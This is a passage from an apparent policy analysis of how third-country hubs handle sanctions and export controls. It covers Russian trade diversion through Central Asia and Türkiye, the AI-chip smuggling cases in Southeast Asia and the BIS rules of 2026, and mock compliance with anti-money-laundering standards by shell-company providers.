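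The studies disagree about how much this trade helped Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues find that the extra exports through the three countries offset less than 10 percent of the fall in direct European exports of sanctioned goods, although the share was above half for more than 450 products. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, find a much larger offset. They used Russian customs records, which give both the country that shipped a product and the country that made it. Imports that a sanctioning country had banned fell by 55 percent relative to other imports. But total imports of the same products from all countries fell by only 27 percent, so other routes made up about half the loss. Imports of sanctioned products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150 percent. Almost all of this increase was rerouting, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the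 sanctioning countries.

Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from their scope. The smaller one covers European goods passing through three small economies, while the larger one covers goods from 35 sanctioning countries passing through any friendly country, including China and Türkiye.

The findings in Ito (2026), *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, are harder to reconcile with those of Egorov and colleagues. Using data up to 2024, Ito tested whether countries that bought more of a product from the EU also sold more of it to Russia, and found only "limited evidence" that they did. Ito's explanation is that China, India and Türkiye mostly sold Russia substitutes for the European goods. If so, much of the trade was not diversion, since a Chinese factory selling its own machine tools isn't passing on anyone's controlled goods. But Ito tested only for goods from the EU, which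 would miss an American or Japanese component resold from China, and did not include Kyrgyzstan or the Emirates among the hubs. The Russian records are better evidence of where the goods came from, provided that importers stated the origin honestly.

Trade statistics are weakest for Hong Kong and the Emirates, because the trader's office and the goods may be in different places. A Western-branded phone assembled in China can go straight to Russia while a company in Hong Kong or Dubai handles the sale. Political sympathy seems to matter as well as geography. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions*, find that after the war began, countries friendly to Russia were 20 percentage points more likely than neutral ones to export military goods there. The difference could reflect government policy or just where Russian buyers felt welcome.

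### No duty and no border

The hubs reply that they never agreed to these sanctions. The UN Security Council has not sanctioned Russia, which has a veto there, so the bans bind only the countries that adopted them. Hong Kong's chief executive, John Lee, said in October 2022 that the city would apply UN sanctions but not those individual governments impose. Hong Kong already licenses trade in strategic goods under its own law. Lee openly declined to enforce other countries' rules, rather than claiming that Hong Kong couldn't.

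Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan can claim incapacity. Both belong to the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union with Russia, Belarus and Armenia. GTR's *Figures reveal likely Russia sanctions evasion hubs* describes how goods move between its members with minimal border checks. Kyrgyzstan does not border Russia, so a lorry from Bishkek crosses Kazakhstan first. A Kyrgyz ban on sales to Russia might also conflict with the union's rules on free trade among members. Kyrgyzstan joined in 2015, so it cannot have given up its border checks to defeat the sanctions of 2022.

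The open border removes only one checkpoint, though. The Kyrgyz government still registers the trading companies and supervises their banks, and it could see from its import records which firms had suddenly started buying machine tools from outside the union. Kyrgyz officials have not claimed to be helpless, either. After the *Financial Times* reported that Kyrgyzstan might sue the EU over possible sanctions, Daniyar Amangeldiev, a senior cabinet member, told The Insider that this was a misunderstanding and that the authorities were ready to act against companies supplying Russia.

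### When Washington threatened the banks

The United States could threaten Turkish banks even though it had no authority over Turkish customs officers. On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allows the US Treasury to impose secondary sanctions (penalties on foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party) on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. The order applies even to conduct entirely outside the United States, according to Debevoise's *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024). A bank cannot plead ignorance, because the Treasury may act whether the bank dealt "knowingly or unknowingly", according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024). A bank that loses access to the American financial system can no longer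 make most payments in dollars.

Turkish banks reacted quickly. They halted Russian transactions for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers, according to the blog Moneyness (2024), which also cites a Reuters figure that Turkish exports to Russia fell 39 percent in January 2024 from a year earlier. bne IntelliNews, in *Indications grow Turkey-Russia trade hit by tightened US sanctions* (2024), puts the fall at 30.4 percent, but the amounts in the same article, $972 million and $551 million, imply about 43 percent. Russia's imports from all countries fell 12.6 percent that month, according to central bank data reported in Ukrainian News' *Russian foreign trade fell to three-year low*. Over the first quarter, its imports from Türkiye and Kazakhstan fell by a third, according to an analysis by the Russian outlet The Bell, cited in bne IntelliNews' *US "strangulation" sanctions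 on banks causing rising panic in Russia's CBR*.

These year-on-year comparisons include any decline during 2023, and the extra flow of sanctioned European goods to Central Asia had been shrinking since March of that year. According to a later article, bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*, overall trade volumes had also not yet changed significantly. Still, Turkish trade fell suddenly within weeks of the order, so the order was probably a large part of the cause.

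The episode shows that Turkish banks could stop payments, but not that Türkiye could have stopped the trade all along. Chupilkin and colleagues had already found signs of banks' influence in data up to 2023. Sanctioned exports to Central Asia and Armenia rose much less for products that usually need a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay the exporter. Banks must check the customer for these letters.

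But the banks stopped far more than the controlled goods, including some payments for Russian oil, which Türkiye was free to buy. A bank can drop a customer on suspicion, whereas a customs officer needs a legal reason to seize goods. The banks also feared losing access to dollars, and the Turkish government could make no comparable threat. It could have told its regulators to demand stricter checks, which would probably have caught something, but the January figures don't show how much.

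Fear of sanctions can reduce legal trade too. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) finds that when sanctioning countries threatened further measures against Russia, trade also fell in many goods that they never sanctioned. The fall in early 2024 could therefore mean that the government had been tolerating trade it was able to stop, or that frightened banks cut off trade the government could not have stopped. A response to pressure is better evidence of tolerance when it comes from the government itself.

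Even after the scare, flows of some high-priority items (products Russia needs for its weapons) from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025, according to a report that bne IntelliNews describes in *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting*.

### The EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan

In June 2023 the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of particular sanctioned goods to a third country through which those goods reach Russia. The EU called this a "last resort measure", according to the Atlantic Council's *EU targets Kyrgyzstan as Brussels seeks to prevent Russian sanctions evasion*. It first used the power almost three years later, against Kyrgyzstan, as part of its 20th sanctions package on 23 April 2026 (European Commission, *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026).

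The ban covers two product codes, for computer-controlled metalworking machines and communications equipment such as routers. In the first ten months of 2025, Kyrgyzstan imported about nine times as many high-priority goods from the EU as before the war and exported thirteen times as many to Russia, according to the decision quoted in RTVI's *«Это не верность России»*. RFE/RL's earlier article *Kyrgyzstan May Be First State Targeted Under EU Anti‑Circumvention Rules* gives the same increases for the two listed products alone. Pre-war trade in these goods was probably small, which makes the increases look larger. But local demand would not easily explain why imports from the EU and exports to Russia rose together.

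The EU did not have to decide whether Kyrgyzstan was unable or unwilling to stop the trade, because it can impose the ban without proof of an intentional violation, as RFE/RL explains. RTVI's Russian version of the decision describes the authorities as unable to prevent the trade despite many requests from the EU. The English announcement, which the Dutch website 1848 reposted as *EU adopts 20th package of sanctions against Russia*, refers to a "systematic and persistent failure" to prevent it. The ban is an intent-neutral response, meaning that results or omissions trigger it, whatever the reason for them. European customs officers enforce the ban, so it works even if Kyrgyz officers do not enforce it.

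Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Kyrgyzstan was being loyal to its own interests and that a large enough benefit justified the risk. This is the clearest statement on record that the trade was a calculated choice, but it comes from the country that received the goods. The Kyrgyz government has not said this.

Kyrgyzstan seems to have remained the only target of the instrument in late 2026. In July the EU listed two companies from Kazakhstan, three from Kyrgyzstan and a Kyrgyz bank (Ismailov, *EU Sanctions Kazakhstan Kyrgyzstan Firms in Latest Russia Package*, 2026). In October it added three people and nine entities for helping Russia get around sanctions (Council of the EU, *Closing loopholes*, 2026). These measures punish particular firms and people, who can be replaced for a registration fee. In November the Commission proposed barring European companies from dealing with cryptocurrency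 providers registered in Kyrgyzstan, but all 27 member states would have to agree (BlackSeaNews, *ЄС готує «удар» по схемі обходу Росією санкцій через Киргизстан*).

Even the April ban had needed unanimity, and RFE/RL's diplomatic sources had expected that Germany might object to protect its machine makers. A similar ban on Türkiye or China would cost European exporters much more, although those countries did more than Central Asia to replace Russia's lost imports. Bapat and colleagues' model of sanctions predicts such leniency towards valuable trading partners. One case cannot confirm the prediction, and the EU may have chosen Kyrgyzstan simply because its figures were so stark.

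## What do the AI-chip diversion cases of 2025 and 2026 show?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have still gained the use of such chips in two main ways. Smugglers move the chips through a third country, much as traders took machine tools to Russia. Or the chips stay in the third country and the Chinese company has remote access, running its work over a network in someone else's data centre. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, says most reported cases of either kind in the past two years passed through Southeast Asia.

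Smuggling restricted chips to China broke American law throughout this period, but until November 2026 many lawyers understood the rules to allow most rentals of those chips to Chinese companies. On that reading, a hub government that allowed these rentals before then was not tolerating a violation.

### The Super Micro servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI technology to China. All three had worked with Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

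In the prosecutors' account, reported in The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The servers went through Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, and later to China in unmarked boxes. At least $510 million worth allegedly did so between late April and mid-May 2025. A worldwide licence requirement for AI chips was due to take effect that May, so the smugglers may have been hurrying to beat it, though that is a guess from the dates.

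Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker made it look as if the servers were still in Southeast Asia by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded the work. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly lied to a US Commerce Department officer who came to inspect the servers.

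Press reports have identified the buyer as a Bangkok firm that lacked the data-centre power to run the servers it bought. If each server cost roughly $400,000 and drew 10 kilowatts, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers, which would need over 60 megawatts before cooling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, advises exporters to check whether a data centre has the infrastructure for its servers, and to look more closely at those of 10 megawatts or more, as *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The seller therefore had good reason to ask about power. A Thai official who knew about the order could have checked with the electricity company, but no public evidence shows that anyone in the Thai government knew.

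On 8 October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts: obstruction of justice and conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027 (UA.News, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*), and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Chang is a fugitive, and the case against both men remains untested. Super Micro said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

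The reported charges do not accuse any government of involvement. If the dummies fooled, even briefly, an American officer who had come to inspect those particular servers, a customs officer comparing a box with its papers would have had little chance of catching the diversion. That supports the claim that border officials were really unable to stop it. It does less to explain how a firm could buy so many servers without anyone asking where it would install them.

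### Megaspeed and Aperia

Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. According to Bloomberg figures in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which made Megaspeed the largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, mentions reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Both figures may be right, since imports and deals are different measures.

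Megaspeed may have bought the chips legally. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* explains that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence until November 2026. A buyer whose ultimate parent was in China did need one, so whether the purchases were legal depends on who owned Megaspeed. Sending the chips on to China would have been illegal, and authorities have been investigating for over two years whether Megaspeed did that.

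Neither the American nor the Singaporean investigation has publicly established that chips were diverted, and Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* reports that US officials accuse a former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang, of working with Chinese intelligence. The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that she has not commented publicly and that China called the spying claims "groundless". If true, the accusation would be evidence that China sponsored any diversion, but it would not show that Singapore's government knew.

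On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. American suppliers now need a licence to deal with them, and BIS will probably refuse one. One of the six is a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had a financial arrangement with a Megaspeed subsidiary. BIS can list a firm for acting against American security or foreign policy interests without the evidence that a conviction would need.

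In a separate criminal case against different people, Singapore prosecutors charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about where the servers would end up. The case is linked to Aperia, another Singapore cloud company. Singapore can act against the alleged diversion without enforcing American export law because deceiving a supplier is a crime under its own law.

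### How the hubs responded

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it promises to act against firms that use its territory to get around them, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) quotes an official statement that the government does "not condone" such firms. In February 2025 Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations. In June they cooperated with an American on-site check at Megaspeed. They also barred Alice Huang from re-entering the country.

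The investigation was still open 21 months later, and Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 24 November 2026 that it would continue (Fathima Zahra H, 2026, *Singapore probe into Nvidia-linked Megaspeed following US trade blacklist*). That is slow, but the American investigation has taken longer. Some of the evidence is also abroad. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained on 13 November that Super Micro had given it only limited cooperation, while the company said it had been responsive.

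According to 2025 figures, Nvidia attributed 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. Wong says the vast majority of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country. Singapore's customs officers cannot open boxes that go straight from a factory in Taiwan to a warehouse in Malaysia. But the buyers are registered in Singapore and the government can ask them for their invoices, so it is more plausible that Singapore cannot inspect the chips than that it cannot check the paperwork.

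Wong also says of chips in Singapore's own data centres that "we know exactly how they are deployed". This claim is close to the opposite of feigned incapacity. If it is true, the government knew which data centres were renting chips to Chinese companies and would struggle to plead ignorance later. The renting was probably legal at the time, so Wong was not admitting that the government tolerated violations. It seems most likely that Singapore treated enforcement as a low priority before February 2025. Its later steps are hard to reconcile with a settled policy of ignoring violations, though outsiders cannot tell whether investigators pursued large customers less eagerly than small ones.

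In February 2025 Malaysia's government denied that the country was a conduit for restricted chips. Five months later it began requiring permits for the export and transshipment of advanced American AI chips, and in June 2026 officers made a seizure at an airport. By comparison, Malaysia took seven years after the *BBC China* case to pass its Strategic Trade Act.

The denial could have been sincere. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If his ministry did not have these figures in 2026, it had little basis for ruling out diversion in early 2025. It may not have thought to collect them, or it may have preferred not to know. Malaysia had a motive for not wanting to know, since its data-centre industry has attracted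 nearly $100 billion in investment since 2021, and Chinese demand for rented computing has helped drive the region's boom.

One seizure shows that Malaysian officers can stop a shipment, but not how often they inspect shipments. To judge enforcement, outsiders would need to know how many permits exporters applied for, how many the ministry refused, and how many shipments officers opened. Few permit applications could mean that the trade has stopped or that traders are ignoring the rule.

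Thailand is the hardest of the three to judge. Both cases involve it, one through the reported Bangkok buyer and the other through a Thai subsidiary of Megaspeed on the Entity List. The main accounts of the cases mention no Thai charges, seizures or permit rule. This could mean that sellers deceived Thai officials too, that chips were a low priority, or that officials knew and let the trade continue. The most useful missing fact is when the US told Thailand of its suspicions. Thai officials could not claim ignorance if they received the buyer's name in 2025 and did nothing, but they had no chance to stop the scheme if they first learned of it from the indictment.

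### The American rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review (2026), one of its two main controls requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the American government considers to have an elevated risk of diversion. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

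BIS will decide each application individually, considering American security and foreign policy, how effective the destination's export-control regime is, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Effectiveness depends mostly on capacity, while coordination depends mostly on will. A cooperative country with few inspectors may do badly on effectiveness, and a country with good laws may do badly on coordination if it refuses to share information. BIS can refuse a licence on either ground without deciding whether the country is unable or unwilling to enforce its controls. To that extent, the licence requirement is an intent-neutral response, like the EU's ban on exports to Kyrgyzstan.

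The second control covers remote access. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to certain companies. These are companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so

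TPP ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

and 12 million TPP is about 758 chips. TechCrunch's figure, relayed by The Vanguard USA, is about 750.

Under the rule, an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing a Chinese customer's work among data centres that share resources, because BIS counts those data centres together. Renting through an intermediary does not help either. If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about the prohibited use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the control also applies when a data centre changes its customers after the chips have arrived. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content to users are exempt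 if the required report is filed.

Exporters and data centres do most of this work, so it can proceed even if the hub's government does nothing. But the exporter depends on what the data centre tells it about its customers, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how far someone may go to deceive an inspector. To check in person, BIS still needs the hub's cooperation, which Singapore has offered.

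### A warning about tolerance

The rule also contains a warning to governments. Asianet Newsable reports that the Commerce Department will monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider measures including import restrictions. Foreign people and firms involved could be added to the Entity List or face temporary export bans. The Vanguard USA gives a similar account, but both outlets paraphrase the warning, and neither defines "tolerate" or says how the department would establish that a country had tolerated evasion. National Law Review's summary of the licensing provisions doesn't include the warning, so it may be a statement of policy rather than a provision with its own procedure.

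The missing definition matters because "tolerate" normally implies that a government knows about the evasion. The department might require evidence of that knowledge, such as a warning the government ignored. Or it might infer tolerance from a large volume of diverted chips, in which case it could also punish a country that had tried and failed to stop the diversion.

Import restrictions would also be a much broader penalty than refusing chips. They could hurt Malaysian or Thai exporters who have nothing to do with computing, and reduce the revenue that pays for customs officers. In the sanctions model of Bapat and colleagues, mistaken accusations are so harmful because they do this kind of damage to honest hosts.

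### Washington's own record

The same questions apply to the United States. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, until November 2026. Some of the hubs were tightening their own controls during those eighteen months.

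| Date | In the hubs | In Washington |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its investigation and charges three men; Malaysia denies being a conduit | The worldwide licence rule awaits its start date |
| May 2025 | | The government says it will not enforce the rule |
| June–July 2025 | Singapore cooperates with a US check at Megaspeed; Malaysia introduces permits | |
| December 2025–May 2026 | | The government approves nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies |
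| June 2026 | Malaysia makes its airport seizure | |
| November 2026 | Malaysia announces disclosure rules; Singapore offers further checks | BIS replaces the worldwide rule and lists Megaspeed |

After the decision of May 2025, sales to companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever the chips were going, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). BIS did not issue guidance confirming this until 31 May 2026, though a spokesperson said the requirement had existed since 2023 (Quartz, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese owned subsidiaries located outside China* describes the uncertainty as a blind spot that took more than a year to fix, and relays a claim that hundreds of thousands of chips went to Chinese-owned subsidiaries because of it.

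Some of the American record looks like real incapacity. BIS is a small agency and cannot visit every warehouse in Southeast Asia, which could explain why it missed the alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks. But a lack of staff cannot explain the public decision not to enforce the worldwide rule, because the government could have left the rule in force and processed licence applications slowly without more inspectors.

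There is also evidence of a motive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of resisting tougher restrictions, according to Anews' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026). President Trump defended Lutnick by saying he had tried to avoid damaging relations with China. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the November rule, so parts of the government seem to have disagreed. If a Malaysian leader had said chip controls were weak because the country needed good relations with China, American officials would probably have called it tolerance. But Trump was defending a reluctance to write stricter rules, which is different from ignoring known smugglers.

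Licensed sales are separate from diversion. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200. Reuters reports that the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026. That is about 1,200 times the number of H100s that would trigger the remote-access control, although the approved chips may not all have been delivered and they differ in computing power.

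A hub could reasonably ask why it should spend money keeping chips from companies that Washington allows to buy them. The best answer is that a licence lets American officials choose the buyer and the chip model. The Super Micro indictment covers Nvidia's newer B200 as well as the H200, so smugglers may supply chips that a licence would not allow. Washington can fairly object to smuggling on these grounds, but they make it harder to present the rule to the hubs as simply keeping AI chips out of China.

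Washington has also been unclear about what was illegal. BIS says in the preamble to the November rule that its existing control on chips "for" Chinese companies always covered more than deliveries to them. On this reading, a sale could need a licence if a Chinese company was the indirect purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advises anyone who violated the existing control to report themselves. But BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network fell outside export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that American controls did not previously bar remote access, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about earlier arrangements "contestable".

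If BIS is right, some data centres in Southeast Asia ran for years on illegally supplied chips. To recognise this, the host governments would have had to apply an interpretation of the export rules that American lawyers still dispute, so it is hard to infer bad faith from their failure to notice.

### Can a hub defect from a rule it never accepted?

Strategic defection requires an agreement to break, and the hubs never agreed to the American chip controls. The United States adopted the controls alone and has changed them several times without needing the hubs' consent. A Singaporean official who lets a shipment pass may hinder American policy, but that by itself does not make Singapore a defector.

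The conditions on the chips bind the companies that buy and resell them, which weakens the reply that a country benefiting from the chips should respect those conditions. A data centre in Johor may have promised its supplier not to pass its chips on, and American law may still apply to the chips after they leave the United States, but neither makes Malaysia's government a party to the promise.

A hub can still break its own commitments. Malaysia has required permits for AI-chip exports since July 2025. If officials knowingly ignored unpermitted exports because the trade was profitable, they would be deliberately lax in enforcing Malaysian law. Singapore could refuse to enforce American controls, but it would still be applying its own fraud law inconsistently if it prosecuted small traders for lying to suppliers and spared a large cloud company that did the same.

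Promises to Washington could also be a basis for accusing Singapore of defection. On 17 November 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, and the American official in charge of export controls, Jeffrey Kessler, agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access to American technology. If those arrangements require Singapore to allow certain inspections in return for chips for its companies, blocking the inspections while keeping the chips would be defection in the ordinary sense. A general promise to cooperate would leave both governments much more room to argue about whether either had broken it.

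The review of each country's regime may push other hubs towards similar bargains, because their companies are more likely to get chips if their governments cooperate, even without a signed agreement. But Washington can change its side of the bargain unilaterally, as it did with the worldwide licence rule. A government that hires inspectors to satisfy BIS may find a year later that BIS no longer wants the rule enforced. That gives it some reason to wait before hiring them, and the delay could look to Washington much like tolerance of diversion.

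## How can a financial centre comply on paper and not in practice?

A government that doubts a foreign rule will last can delay hiring inspectors, or it can pass the required law at once and rarely enforce it. The second is paper compliance, in which a state has the required laws and agencies but the required conduct does not follow. This suits some financial centres because they can show foreign governments the required laws and still sell customers secrecy or light supervision.

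### What the customers buy

A shell company has no real business of its own. A customer can set one up online within days, for between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, according to *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022). The law treats the company as a person, so it can own property and hold a bank account. Most shell companies have legitimate uses, such as running a joint venture. Shell companies help criminals when nobody can identify the beneficial owner, the real person who controls the company.

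*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes how Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons to Iran in December 2009. Officials traced the charter to a New Zealand company whose only director, Lu Zhang, worked at a Burger King in Auckland. A firm that forms companies for clients had paid her fifteen dollars for each document she signed. New Zealand law allowed a stand-in director, so the firm had acted legally, and the investigators never found the company's owner.

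The leading industrial countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its standards require governments to be able to identify any company's beneficial owner, and require corporate service providers, the firms that form companies, to verify their customers' identities. In 2000 the FATF began to blacklist countries that had not put its standards into law, most of them tax havens, which charge foreign companies little or no tax. It had removed every country from the list by 2007.

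A country can get off such a list without changing much. Imagine an island that requires providers to keep a certified copy of every owner's passport. It employs two supervisors, who check only that each provider has signed a statement that it keeps the copies. Providers that don't ask for the passport attract customers who would otherwise go elsewhere, and the island collects a yearly fee from each company. When a foreign prosecutor asks who owns one of the companies, the island truthfully answers that it cannot find out, but it chose that incapacity, as Arland did with its six inspectors.

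### Shopping for an untraceable company

Around 2011, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested 3,771 company-formation providers in 181 countries by sending them 7,456 emails from 21 invented consultants. Each consultant wanted a company that would limit his taxes and liability and keep his affairs confidential, and nearly all asked which identity documents the provider needed. The researchers counted a provider as compliant if it wanted a certified copy of photo identification, partly compliant if it accepted an uncertified copy, and non-compliant if it asked for no photo identification.

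The team assigned different emails to providers at random to see which details changed their answers. The baseline consultant came from a small, rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. Another worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, and a third came from a country associated with terrorism and worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. Some emails quoted the FATF rule, mentioned legal penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

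Most emails received no answer. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that, of the providers that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent asked for none. Outside the United States, providers offered a company without identification in response to 8.7 percent of the baseline emails and 8.9 percent of those from the corrupt-looking official. The rate fell to 5.4 percent for the terrorism profile, mainly because fewer providers replied.

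Quoting the FATF rule had no significant effect on compliance. But when an email falsely claimed that the Internal Revenue Service enforced the rule, American providers made fewer offers without identification (7.6 percent of emails instead of 11.1). These results fit poorly with Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from unclear rules rather than bad faith. In a later survey, about 70 percent of providers did not know the international standards, so telling them the rule should have helped if ignorance was the problem. But the test is weak, because the rule was quoted by a customer trying to get around it, not by a government explaining the law.

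### Why did tax havens do better than rich countries?

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) compared tax havens, developing countries and members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. It used more than 2,100 requests, some from the baseline consultants and others from consultants who quoted the FATF rule, either alone or with a mention of penalties or proper conduct.

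| Response | Tax havens | OECD countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 33.5% | 46.6% | 55.5% |
| Certified photo identification required | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| No photo identification required | 4.8% | 13.1% | 7.9% |
| No photo identification required, as a share of replies | 7% | 25% | 18% |

The last row is calculated from the other figures. Providers in tax havens were the most careful on both identification measures. Providers in developing countries were the least likely to insist on a certified copy, but those in rich countries were the most likely to ask for no identification. American providers, whom the team tested with separate emails, replied to only 660 of 2,996 requests, but 274 of those replies offered a company without identification.

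Zimmerman infers that rich countries are probably unwilling to comply rather than unable. This seems right as far as money goes, because a provider can ask for a passport copy in minutes and the United States can afford to inspect providers. However, the experiment measured the behaviour of firms, not governments. In the United States, individual states regulate company formation, and a provider that broke the FATF standard may not have broken American law. Some of the American failure was therefore due to a missing law rather than weak enforcement of an existing one. Developing countries may also have lacked supervisors, but the emails are not evidence either way.

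Allred and colleagues suggest that the havens did better because a small economy that depends on forming companies has much to lose from a blacklist. If that is the reason, the havens found the capacity to enforce once failure threatened their economies. But the experiment followed each provider only until it said which documents it wanted. A haven could collect every passport and still take years to give a foreign prosecutor the name of a company's owner.

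Countries' written laws were poor predictors of what providers did. Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared the experiment's results with a database of financial laws and found that differences in the laws explained about 17 percent of the variation in compliance. The FATF's own country grades were worse predictors. Grades on two of the three relevant standards did not significantly predict how providers behaved, and grades on the third, about beneficial owners, explained less than 4 percent of the variation. Part of the problem was that many countries had not complied even on paper. The FATF had graded only 26 of 160 countries as largely or fully compliant with the beneficial-owner standard.

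When the team repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many governments had tightened their laws, offers without identification had risen slightly, from 8.7 to 10 percent of emails, and requests for certified identification had fallen from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. The results were preliminary and the pool of providers had changed, so they suggest that compliance had not improved but are weaker evidence that it had declined.

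Public registers of beneficial owners were one of the main reforms of that decade. Britain required owners to declare themselves but did not check what they wrote, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". The experiment did not take such registers into account, because it measured only whether providers asked for documents. For *Banking bad?* (2024), the same team, Findley, Nielson and Sharman, formed shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. The banks, too, largely ignored how risky the customer looked.

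### Mock compliance after the Asian crisis

After the 1997 financial crisis, outsiders pressed several Asian governments to adopt Western standards of financial regulation. In *Governing finance*, Walter (2008) examined bank supervision in Indonesia, corporate governance in Thailand, and both topics in Malaysia and South Korea. He found "varying degrees of cosmetic or 'mock' compliance".

Walter expects this outcome when a government faces strong outside pressure and real compliance would heavily burden the private sector. In these countries the crisis was deep and families owned many of the large firms, so enforcing the standards was politically difficult. For example, a rule that requires independent directors threatens a family that runs a company through its board. The family can appoint a friend who meets the formal definition, and if the regulator accepts him, both the foreign lender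 and the family are satisfied.

Walter's two conditions also suggest that pretence should be rare when either is missing. A government under pressure may as well comply fully if complying is easy, and one under no pressure can openly ignore the standard. Pretence also requires conduct to be harder for outsiders to check than law. A foreign inspector can read a statute in an afternoon but needs months to learn whether a director ever votes against the family.

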